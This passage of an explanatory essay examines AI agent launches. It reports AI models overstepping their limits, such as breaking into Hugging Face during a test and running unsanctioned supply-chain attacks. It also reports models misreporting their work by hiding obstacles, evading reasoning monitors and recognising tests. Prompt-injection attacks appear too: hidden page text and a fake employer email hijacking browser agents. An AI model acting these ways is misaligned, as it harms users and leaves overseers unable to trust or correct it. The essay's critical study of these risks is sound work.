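A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the web page as one long sequence of text, and its training determines which parts it acts on. The model usually acts on the right parts, but nothing in the software guarantees that it will. The developer can't tell it to ignore all instructions on web pages either, because a user who asks the agent to return a pair of shoes wants it to follow the shop's return instructions.

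Training a model to resist known attacks also makes similar ones less likely to work, but attackers can keep writing new ones. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that experts call the risk "a feature not a bug" for this reason. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which also never end. The Decoder, an AI news site, finds the comparison misleading because scams exploit human inattention, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in the models. This difference matters for a launch because the developer chose to build a product on a model with that flaw.

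### Three launches

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced a trial with 1,000 subscribers in August 2025. Anthropic had tried 123 attacks, covering 29 scenarios, on an agent that acted without asking for approval. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. Before Anthropic added the new safeguards, one email posing as a message from the employer got Claude to delete the user's emails.

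Anthropic also limited the pilot by blocking financial sites and some other risky categories, having Claude ask before purchases and other high-risk actions, and looking for testers whose work wasn't sensitive. It said it wanted attack rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release, but didn't name a figure.

Three months later, Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on its Max plan. In 2026, as announced in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Anthropic extended it to all paid plans and let the agent approve its own actions if a classifier, a separate automated check, rated them safe and consistent with the user's request.

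| Release | Who got access | Test | Successful attacks, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers | 123 attacks | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Automated attacker with 100 attempts per scenario | 1.4% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| 2026 | All paid plans | Stronger attacks from professional testers | 0% (Claude Opus 5), 0.3% (Claude Fable 5) |

Each row uses a different test, so the table makes the fall in risk look smoother than it was. When Anthropic tried the stronger 2026 attacks on Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025, 16.7% succeeded. Anthropic had relied on a 1.4% rate when it expanded access to much the same product, and it already called that rate a "meaningful risk". The two tests differ in several ways, but a rate measured at launch is little help in predicting how a product will handle attacks that nobody has invented yet.

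OpenAI released Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said OpenAI had tested the agent extensively and added overlapping safeguards, but that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem" (Fortune, 2025). That December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an automated attacker it had trained to find new attacks. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sent the chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI trained the agent against the new attacks and updated Atlas for all users. It also wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and it did not publish how often attacks succeed with the update.

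Perplexity, an AI search company, launched its Comet browser in July 2025. Researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, soon showed that hidden text on a page could make Comet's agent access the user's email account. Perplexity's first fix was incomplete, and Brave reported that a later one was too. In October, Perplexity acknowledged that the problem required rethinking security from the ground up, and it made Comet free to everyone the same month.

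### What a 1% success rate means

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, though more slowly than if the attempts were independent. With independent attempts, a 1% chance per attempt would become a 50% chance of at least one success within 69 attempts and about 63% within 100. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Independent attempts at 4.7% would have reached 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The gap is probably because the model is vulnerable in some situations and very resistant in others, where further attempts achieve little. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 when it controlled a computer through the screen. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8%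 of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200, whereas independent attempts would have passed 98% within 20.

Assuming that repeated attacks on one user's agent succeed or fail independently can overstate the chance that at least one succeeds. An attacker can also reach many users at once by putting the same text on a public page or in thousands of emails. If 100,000 agents read it and each has a 1% chance of obeying, the expected number of hijacked agents is 1,000, whether or not the outcomes are independent. Because the agents share a model, the actual number may be closer to zero or to 100,000.

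Most pages contain no attack, so an ordinary user's risk is much lower than 1%. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent reads 50 pages a day, that 1 page in 100,000 contains an attack, and that 1% of attacks succeed. The agent would have about a 1 in 550 chance of being hijacked in a year. With a million users, about 1,800 agents would be hijacked each year, and the number would grow if attackers planted more attacks as agents became popular.

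### The newest rates

Published results from the second half of 2026 range from zero to more than half, depending on the test.

| Model and setting | Attack | Measure | Without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, browser | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Attempts that succeeded | 3.7% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, mixed tasks | Gray Swan's collected attacks | At least one success in 15 attempts | 1.0% | Not reported |
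| GPT-6 Astra, mixed tasks | Gray Swan's collected attacks | At least one success in 15 attempts | Not reported | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, coding | Gray Swan's strongest automated attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | 56.9% | 12.8% |

The browser result comes from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. The safeguards were probes that look for injected instructions in what the agent reads, and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. They helped the older Opus 4.8 even more, cutting its attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.08%. For Opus 5, none of 1,290 attempts succeeded, but these covered only 129 situations. If each situation counts as one trial, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 2.3% on the true rate. Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 adds that testers first developed its browser attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the zero doesn't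 show how the newer models would do against someone who had studied them.

Gray Swan's collection contains about 1,800 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. The attacks are meant to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise systems or make payments while coding, using tools or controlling a computer. OpenAI reports that 8.5% of these attacks succeeded against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's own automated test, 0.21% of attacks succeeded, but OpenAI had trained Astra with the same kind of automated attacker.

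The coding result is the most worrying, although it isn't about browsers. Gray Swan trained the new attacker for longer than its previous one, on the same 40 scenarios it later used for the test. Anthropic reasonably says this makes the test easier for the attacker than a real attack would be, since outsiders seldom know their target so well or get so many attempts. But the model hadn't changed, and the attack success rate against Opus 5 without probes rose from 2.7% with the previous attacker to 90.9% with the new one.

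The same test showed that a safeguard against misuse had made the product easier to hijack. When a request to Fable 5.1 looks like hacking, Anthropic sometimes passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Anthropic would have missed the problem if it had tested Fable 5.1 alone.

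Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which has since been released, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test. Opus 5's success against prompt injection in browsers depends on safeguards outside the model and on the attacks Anthropic chose, so a headline in The Decoder suggesting that Opus 5 may have solved the problem sounds more final than the evidence allows.

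### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

A developer can also make successful attacks less harmful. In the invented example, 1,800 agents are hijacked each year. If all of them are signed in to email and shopping accounts, the average loss might be $2,000, or $3.6 million in total. If they work without access to any accounts, the main harm is usually a failed task. With an average loss of $20, the total falls to $36,000, although the attack success rate is still 1%.

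OpenAI recommends this logged-out mode whenever a task doesn't need an account. It also suggests signing in only to the sites a task requires, and giving specific instructions instead of asking the agent to take "whatever action is needed". Claude's users can grant or withdraw access to each website. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that ordinary software check every action against the user's permissions, a safeguard that works even if the attacker has fooled the model.

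Unfortunately, much of a browser agent's usefulness comes from access to the user's accounts. For example, it can't sort a user's email without opening it. Anthropic advertises that Claude can use a person's existing logins to reach internal dashboards and old systems that it has no other way to connect to.

As a compromise, the agent can keep its access but ask the user before sending a message or buying something. If users in the example read each request carefully and stop 90% of the harm, losses fall from $3.6 million to $360,000. But users who have approved a hundred harmless requests may stop reading them (confirmation fatigue). If they stop only 20% of the harm, losses are still about $2.9 million. The confirmation screen would look the same in the developer's tests in both cases.

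Anthropic has reported that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove fatigue, but it does mean that users see a dangerous request among many that they should approve. The design of the request also matters. In a 2013 study of 25 million browser warnings, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found that people ignored 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but less than a quarter of its warnings about malware and phishing. Rare, specific warnings probably keep people's attention better than frequent ones.

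Anthropic's answer to this problem is automatic approval, in which a classifier approves actions in place of the user. Its help page describes this as the default in the side panel of Cowork, its agent for office work. A classifier doesn't get tired, but it can make the same mistake for every user on the same day, and users no longer have a chance to notice. It would be sensible to let the classifier approve routine clicks and still require a person to approve payments, data exports and deletions, as TechRepublic also recommends.

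### Demonstrations and real victims

Most of the publicly documented attacks on browser agents are demonstrations. Brave's researchers attacked Comet to show that it was possible, and OpenAI's automated attacker wrote the resignation letter in a test. OECD's *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the Atlas problem as harm that has already occurred, although OpenAI's post describes an exploit the company found internally and identifies no victims.

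A coding tool provides better evidence of harm. In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, a coding assistant, and developers downloaded it about 4,000 times in eight hours. Days earlier, a security researcher had shown that prompt injection against the AI agent that sorted Cline's bug reports could expose the credentials needed to publish new versions. The unauthorised version installed another AI agent without permission but is not known to have done much damage.

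Anthropic says it collects some attacks by monitoring real use, so people are apparently already trying to attack browser agents. It hasn't said how many users they have harmed. Victims may not know they were attacked, because an agent can leak an email and still finish the user's task. The small number of known victims is therefore only weak evidence that browser agents are safe.

### The case for launching

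Anthropic argued in 2025 that internal tests can't reproduce the variety of real browsing, and that a pilot would reveal which protections worked. It now adds each new successful attack to a library that it uses to train later models and safeguards. Competitors were already releasing browser agents, so holding Claude back wouldn't have kept people from using one.

These arguments support the pilot better than they support a general release. A pilot with a thousand volunteers and no access to banking sites can teach a developer a lot at limited risk, although some of that risk falls on people who email the volunteers and never agreed to take part. Expanding from a thousand users to millions increases the harm much more than it increases what the developer learns. OpenAI also found its resignation attack without exposing any users to it, so developers can learn some of this without a launch.

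Browser agents have real benefits, but the benefits and risks differ greatly between users. An agent that fills in forms on an old supplier website may save an office worker hours a week without ever reading text from outsiders. An agent that helps with a personal inbox has to read strangers' messages while it has access to private ones, and this combination makes prompt injection dangerous. A developer could therefore launch the form-filling agent well before the inbox agent.

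### The case against, and the lesson of Challenger

Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", called Anthropic's original 11.2% attack success rate "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such agents could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. OpenAI says it wants people to trust its agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. Willison replies that he could lend a friend his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing it, whereas an AI system faces none.

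Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never eliminate prompt injection the way they did SQL injection, a similar attack on databases. It advised against using language models in systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk. The research firm Gartner went further and told companies to ban AI browsers for now, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says prompt injection attacks are a serious threat for AI browsers*. A ban is easier to justify for a company with a lot of confidential data than for a person comparing hotel prices.

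Another argument against these launches is that people can come to accept a known fault. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle's booster rockets had joints sealed with rubber O-rings, which hot gas was never supposed to damage. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They analysed the damage and concluded that the joint had enough safety margin, so the shuttle kept flying. More damage followed on later flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more normal.

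On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, recommended against launching Challenger the next day because cold could stiffen the boosters' O-rings. They wanted to wait for at least 53°F, the lowest temperature of any previous launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. The shuttle launched at about 36°F and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

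Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules but had come, over several years, to treat a departure from the design as an acceptable risk. She called this the normalization of deviance, and rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule. In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI, arguing that companies are growing used to trusting unreliable model outputs because nothing terrible has happened yet.

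Browser agents fit this pattern in some respects. Companies launched them with a fault they admitted, and no known disaster followed. Within about a year, Anthropic had expanded access from a thousand people to every paying customer and stopped requiring users to approve each action. The absence of disasters is even less reassuring here than it was for the shuttle. Cold weather endangered the shuttle regardless of what anyone stood to gain, but criminals may well ignore browser agents until enough people have connected them to valuable accounts.

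In other respects, the comparison is unfair to Anthropic. NASA kept flying with a joint that hadn't improved, whereas Anthropic relaxed its controls after adding safeguards and measuring a large fall in successful attacks. It also replaced its test with a harder one when attacks stopped succeeding. But it hasn't published what result would make it tighten the controls again. It could commit, for example, to restoring manual approval for consequential actions whenever a new attack gets past its browser safeguards more than 1% of the time.

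## Why did OpenAI release GPT-6 Astra, cancel GPT-6.1 Astra and release GPT-6.2 Astra?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. It knew of weaknesses in all three models. Each model also did worse than its predecessor on at least one kind of test, so such a regression alone is not enough to stop a launch at OpenAI.

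### A stricter standard after July

In July, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking ability. MacRumors (2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model that was not Astra. OpenAI had asked the models only to complete the test.

OpenAI's later tests suggest that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, the weakness was in its research systems. During the two-week training pause, which also affected Astra, OpenAI isolated those systems better, monitored more of what its agents did and raised its alignment standard for models. A large training run for future versions of Astra stayed on hold until 28 August.

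Altman explained the slowdown by saying that OpenAI had always promised to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this as a sign that Astra itself was misaligned. Two weeks later, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Both claims could be true, since OpenAI's most aligned model may still not be aligned enough for its abilities.

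The break-in probably led OpenAI to take it more seriously when an agent strays from its task, a fault that can seem like mere overeagerness until the agent attacks another company. OpenAI then built a test around the incident and used Astra's tendency to stay within scope as one of its main arguments for releasing it.

### GPT-6 Astra: better behaved and harder to monitor

OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework, two days before releasing it. In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in well-defended software and built working attacks on them. OpenAI therefore had to guard against criminals using the model and against the model taking harmful actions no one had asked for.

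OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusal training. In a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is still too many to rely on refusals alone, because an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI also added automated filters, stricter refusals for accounts it considers risky, and tight limits on who can use the model's strongest hacking abilities. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got the model first so that they could fix their own vulnerabilities.

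The test based on Hugging Face was the honeypot, which had a tempting target planted out of bounds. OpenAI built it from the hardest tasks in the evaluation its agents had been running in July. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the target in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI's launch page gives Sol's rate as 48% for what appears to be the same test, and the system card gives 55.4% at the highest reasoning setting. The gap between the models is very large on any of these figures, but a reader would need to know why the figures differ before using one as a limit.

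In another test, each run began just after an automated reviewer had blocked one of the agent's actions. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever a customer's agent uses tools, and automatically stops work that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the user may then have to review the action. If a company has built Astra into its own software, the task ends. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security, but accepted those interruptions to reduce the remaining risk.

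OpenAI released Astra despite the decline in monitoring. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, acknowledged that Astra could sometimes escape its monitors when researchers told it to. OpenAI argued that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It also found no evidence that the model was hiding messages in ordinary-looking reasoning.

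In OpenAI's favour, Forkast reports that monitors given only Astra's actions did better than they had with Sol, even though Astra's reasoning had become less informative. Such monitors are useful because they don't depend on the model writing down its thinking, but they are less useful for detecting harm that looks like ordinary work, such as a subtle error inserted into a long program. Forkast also reports that the researchers Tomek Korbak and Marcus Williams publicly expressed deep concern that the reasoning had become less informative, and describes this as internal dissent.

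OpenAI had a reasonable case for launching Astra, since blocking it would have left customers with Sol, which behaved worse. The weak point in that case is that Astra is more capable, so its serious incidents could do more damage. Astra's rate of serious flags in the replayed coding tasks was half of Sol's, but if each serious incident did more than twice as much damage on average, that would outweigh the improvement. OpenAI measured how often the models misbehaved in those tasks, but the difference in damage per incident is much harder to measure.

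### The UK institute's opposite result

The UK AI Security Institute also tested Astra before its release and found that the model had got worse at something very similar to what OpenAI's honeypot measures. The institute published the results on 28 September, the day the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra became public.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes security exercises in which the model had a task but no permission to attack anyone outside the exercise. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the target relies on. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra did this in 29.2% of the simulations. AISI found lower rates of unsanctioned attacks for GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5.

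AISI got these numbers under unusual conditions. Other language models simulated everything Astra interacted with, so it never touched a real system, and it may have suspected this. AISI also turned off the classifiers that block hacking in the public product, to see what the model would attempt without them. An ordinary customer's agent is very unlikely to behave this way in 29% of its tasks.

The missing safeguards don't explain why the two sets of tests rank the models differently, because OpenAI ran its honeypot without those safeguards too. The rankings may differ because OpenAI's test was closer to what it had trained for, and a model can learn to avoid one kind of trap without learning the general rule. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the system card to clarify how the honeypot relates to Astra's training and to the July incident, and to say which of its alignment tests it had built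 after training.

Another explanation is the wording of the instructions. OpenAI claims that Astra is far more likely than Sol to respect *explicit* restrictions. AISI's results are consistent with that, since Astra's attacks on outside targets almost disappeared when the instructions clearly ruled out using the internet. Astra seems to be good at obeying stated restrictions but much worse at inferring unstated ones.

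A developer can partly fix this by adding a standard set of boundaries to every security task. It is harder to fix for agents in general, because a person who asks an agent to book a venue, for example, doesn't think to tell it not to use a colleague's password to check the calendar.

The most obvious rule for launches is that a new agent should stay within scope at least as well as the old one. GPT-6 Astra passes this rule on OpenAI's tests but fails it on AISI's, so anyone who adopts the rule has to say in advance whose tests count and what happens when the results conflict.

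### GPT-6.1 Astra: worse on scope and honesty

Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra within days or weeks. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. OpenAI dropped the release after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing.

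Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra had regressed in two areas and wasn't reliable enough to release safely. The model was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision to cancel the release. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the test scores or the standard the model had to meet.

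The two faults are worse together than either is alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent oversteps its authority in 1 task in 100 and hides one in ten of these oversteps from the user. The rate of hidden oversteps is then 1 in 1,000 tasks. If a new version is twice as likely to overstep and twice as likely to hide it, the rate of hidden oversteps, which nobody corrects, rises to 4 in 1,000. A developer that checks each test score against its own limit could miss this fourfold increase, because each score has only doubled.

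OpenAI could have launched GPT-6.1 Astra with restrictions, as it had done with GPT-6 Astra, such as telling the agent to ask before every purchase, message or use of a new tool. But such instructions had helped GPT-6 Astra much less than they helped Sol, and they might have done little for a model whose fault was that it didn't ask. Software outside the model could have enforced the pauses, but that would have removed much of the reason for the upgrade, since the model's main advantage was that it could work alone for longer. OpenAI hasn't said whether it considered restrictions.

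The cancellation was also a fairly small inconvenience for customers. They waited seven weeks for a better model, and in the meantime they had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old and safer on these two points. OpenAI gave up more, because it had finished a stronger product while competing closely with other developers. Zeff calls it rare for a major developer to drop a release over safety.

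The cancellation applied only to GPT-6.1 Astra. Davis (2026), summarising the Journal's report, writes that OpenAI would investigate the failures and use the same base model for further research. On 26 October, four weeks after the cancellation, OpenAI published safety information on another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes sections on respecting warnings, respecting the automated reviewer, the honeypot and deceiving users. These sections cover much the same topics as the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed.

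### GPT-6.2 Astra: launched with regressions

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as a model for customers' hardest projects that does better professional work at lower cost. OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity, the same rating as GPT-6 Astra. It was also the company's first public model to reach High for AI self-improvement, the category for models that could speed up AI research.

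OpenAI reported at the start of the system card that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those resembling an agent's work. It then acknowledged several regressions, which *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through one by one. The model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and less resistant to jailbreaks. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

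Of these problems, OpenAI's opening summary gives a specific remedy only for jailbreaks. The company adjusted which requests the model refuses to make it more cautious about high-risk ones. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with reporting the problem plainly but says the change only partly fixed it. Models adjusted this way usually refuse some harmless requests as well.

It is more surprising that GPT-6.2 Astra regressed in reporting obstacles, because OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra seven weeks before the launch, partly for dishonest reporting. Suppose a user asks an agent to update 200 customer records, and 12 of them are locked. If the agent reports that the update is finished without mentioning the 12, it has misled the user. That is close to the dishonesty that Jain described in GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also calls it deception, in a section of the system card titled "Blocker Deception".

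OpenAI may have had good reasons to release GPT-6.2 Astra despite the regression. Failing to mention an obstacle could be less serious than denying having taken an action, because the user will often discover that the work is incomplete. The regression may also have been much smaller. And GPT-6.2 Astra had apparently not become worse at staying within scope, so its omissions would less often hide unauthorized actions.

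Mowshowitz argues that even the unchanged scores are bad news. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and the problems to become harder, so a model that only matches the last one's score is falling behind. This is plausible because the models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. As an invented example, suppose GPT-6 Astra recognised half of its tests, behaved perfectly in those, and failed 10% of the rest, for a measured failure rate of 5%. If GPT-6.2 Astra recognised 60% of its tests, also behaved perfectly in those, and failed 12.5% of the rest, its measured rate would still be 5%, even though it failed a quarter more often when it didn't think it was being tested. OpenAI can't rule out such an effect just by showing that the scores match.

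Mowshowitz goes too far when he says it is safe to assume that future Astras will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. Two models in a row are a worrying trend, but they are not enough to support "always". OpenAI can also make its tests more realistic, as it did by replaying real work.

His point about rising stakes has better support. In December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that both models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into a simulated company network. Its designers had secured the network properly and had not planted a way in. The rate of scope violations that was tolerable in a weaker agent may not be tolerable in one that can break into such a network.

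### Why one regression blocks a launch and another doesn't

The table shows how each model compared with its predecessor. For both GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2, that was presumably GPT-6 Astra.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Released | Cancelled | Released |
| Staying within scope | Better in OpenAI's tests, worse in AISI's | Worse | About the same on most agent tests |
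| Honest reporting | Better | Worse | Worse at mentioning obstacles |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Better | No public result | Worse, partly remedied |
| Monitoring of reasoning | Worse | No public result | Worse in some tests |

The simplest rule that fits these decisions is that OpenAI won't release an agent if the company's own tests show it has become worse at staying within scope. The rule would be sensible because a scope violation does harm directly, and after July OpenAI had a clear example of how much. Weaker monitoring would not block a launch under this rule because it only makes harm harder to catch.

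Other rules fit these decisions equally well. OpenAI may block a launch when a regression of any kind is large, when two serious faults combine, or when no available fix would leave the product worth selling. Three decisions are too few to tell these rules apart, and all of them are compatible with OpenAI's public explanation that the cancelled model fell short of the bar.

OpenAI has twice accepted a regression in monitoring, which makes it the clearest example of a regression the company accepts. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI doesn't seem to have a plan to reverse the decline, and that monitoring the model's reasoning will soon have little value where it matters most. He concedes that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage. His criticism is slightly unfair, since OpenAI says it is working to preserve monitoring and to develop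 ways of auditing a model that don't rely on its reasoning. But that work is still research, and customers already have the less monitorable model.

A developer that compares each model only with the last can also underestimate the combined effect of two declines in a row. Suppose OpenAI's monitors caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour, 80% of GPT-6 Astra's and 70% of GPT-6.2 Astra's. Each step might seem tolerable, but the share they missed would have tripled, from 10% to 30%. OpenAI's promised limit on further decline would prevent this if it were measured from Sol, but it would reset with each release if it were measured from the latest model.

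Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra kept OpenAI's standard for honesty from slipping. Suppose that GPT-6 Astra misreported its work in 2% of tasks, GPT-6.1 in 6% and GPT-6.2 in 3%. Because OpenAI never released GPT-6.1, GPT-6.2 would be compared with GPT-6, and its 3% would be a regression that the company had to disclose and defend. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1, the same 3% would have looked like a big improvement.

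### What outsiders can't check

OpenAI published long system cards for the two models it released, but only a few sentences about the one it cancelled. This is understandable, because a system card is meant for people who will use the model. But it leaves outsiders knowing very little about the model that would show them where OpenAI sets its standard for release.

Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra is much better than GPT-6.1 Astra on the faults that stopped the earlier launch. OpenAI may have fixed most of the problem in seven weeks and honestly reported what remained. Or it may have loosened its release standard because a second cancellation in a row would have been much more damaging than the first. OpenAI's statements about the decisions don't rule out either explanation. Everyone at the company could have acted in good faith in both cases, since an unwritten standard can shift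 without anyone deciding to change it.

OpenAI could settle most of this with little work. If it still has GPT-6.1 Astra for research, as Davis's summary implies, it could run the same tests of scope and honest reporting on all three Astra models and publish the scores side by side, along with the size of each test. It could do this without describing in detail how any of the models misbehaved. The scores would show that OpenAI's limit for each fault is above the rate it accepted in GPT-6.2 and, if that fault alone was enough to block a launch, no higher than the rate it rejected in GPT-6.1.

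Publishing such a comparison would also constrain OpenAI somewhat, which may be one reason to expect the company to be reluctant. Once the rejected model's score is public, customers and regulators can ask about any later model that scores as badly.

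## Can an AI agent be recalled after launch?

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 Astra with known regressions is easier to defend if the company can withdraw the model once those regressions start to cause harm. Most agents run on servers that their developers control, so developers can usually cut off access within hours. But cutting off access doesn't undo what the agent has already done, and an unprepared developer may have to switch off everything to stop one fault.

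### The options

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five kinds of restriction that a developer can impose on a model after launch. The paper focuses on catastrophic risks, but the same restrictions work for ordinary faults. The table applies them to the hypothetical email agent.

| Restriction | Example for the email agent | What the developer needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
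| Users | Suspend everyone except a few hospitals with no substitute | Verified identities and a list of customers who can't do without the agent |
| Frequency of use | Cap each account at 20 messages an hour | Controls on each account and a record of normal use |
| Capabilities or features | Let the agent draft messages but not send them | A separate switch for each ability |
| Type of use | Ban legal and medical correspondence | Knowledge of what customers use the agent for, and terms that allow the ban |
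| Shutdown | Withdraw the agent, with or without an older version in its place | A working fallback and contracts that permit the interruption |

Companies have since used several of these measures. OpenAI returned ChatGPT's users to an older model in 2025. In 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models, restored one to approved organisations only, and added a filter to the other. Limits on frequency came earlier. In February 2023, Microsoft capped the length and number of conversations with its Bing chatbot after long ones produced disturbing replies. Developers have mostly restricted types of use at launch, as when Anthropic blocked financial sites in its browser pilot.

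### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), users reported that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas.

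OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reward signals determine which responses a model learns to give more often, and users sometimes favour agreeable ones. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

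The update did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions. None of the tests OpenAI used for launch decisions measured sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use, and they seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who try out each model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

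OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update that had scored well. It launched the update because of the positive results from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor reason to overrule the testers. OpenAI had relied partly on users' ratings both to train the update and to judge it, so the fault could have raised the score. OpenAI could have tested the testers' concern directly, for example by giving both versions 200 plainly bad plans and counting how many each endorsed. A delay of a few days would have done little harm, because users already had a working model.

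The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation), which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

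OpenAI's first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI published a second account that disclosed the testers' concerns and announced new launch rules. The company would consider blocking a launch over hallucination, deception, reliability or personality issues, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations, which it had not done for this update.

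The new rule doesn't specify how strong a tester's impression has to be, so OpenAI could face the same evidence again and still launch.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also gave a few cybersecurity partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both. Anthropic said the department acted because Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that let them use the model to find software vulnerabilities, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

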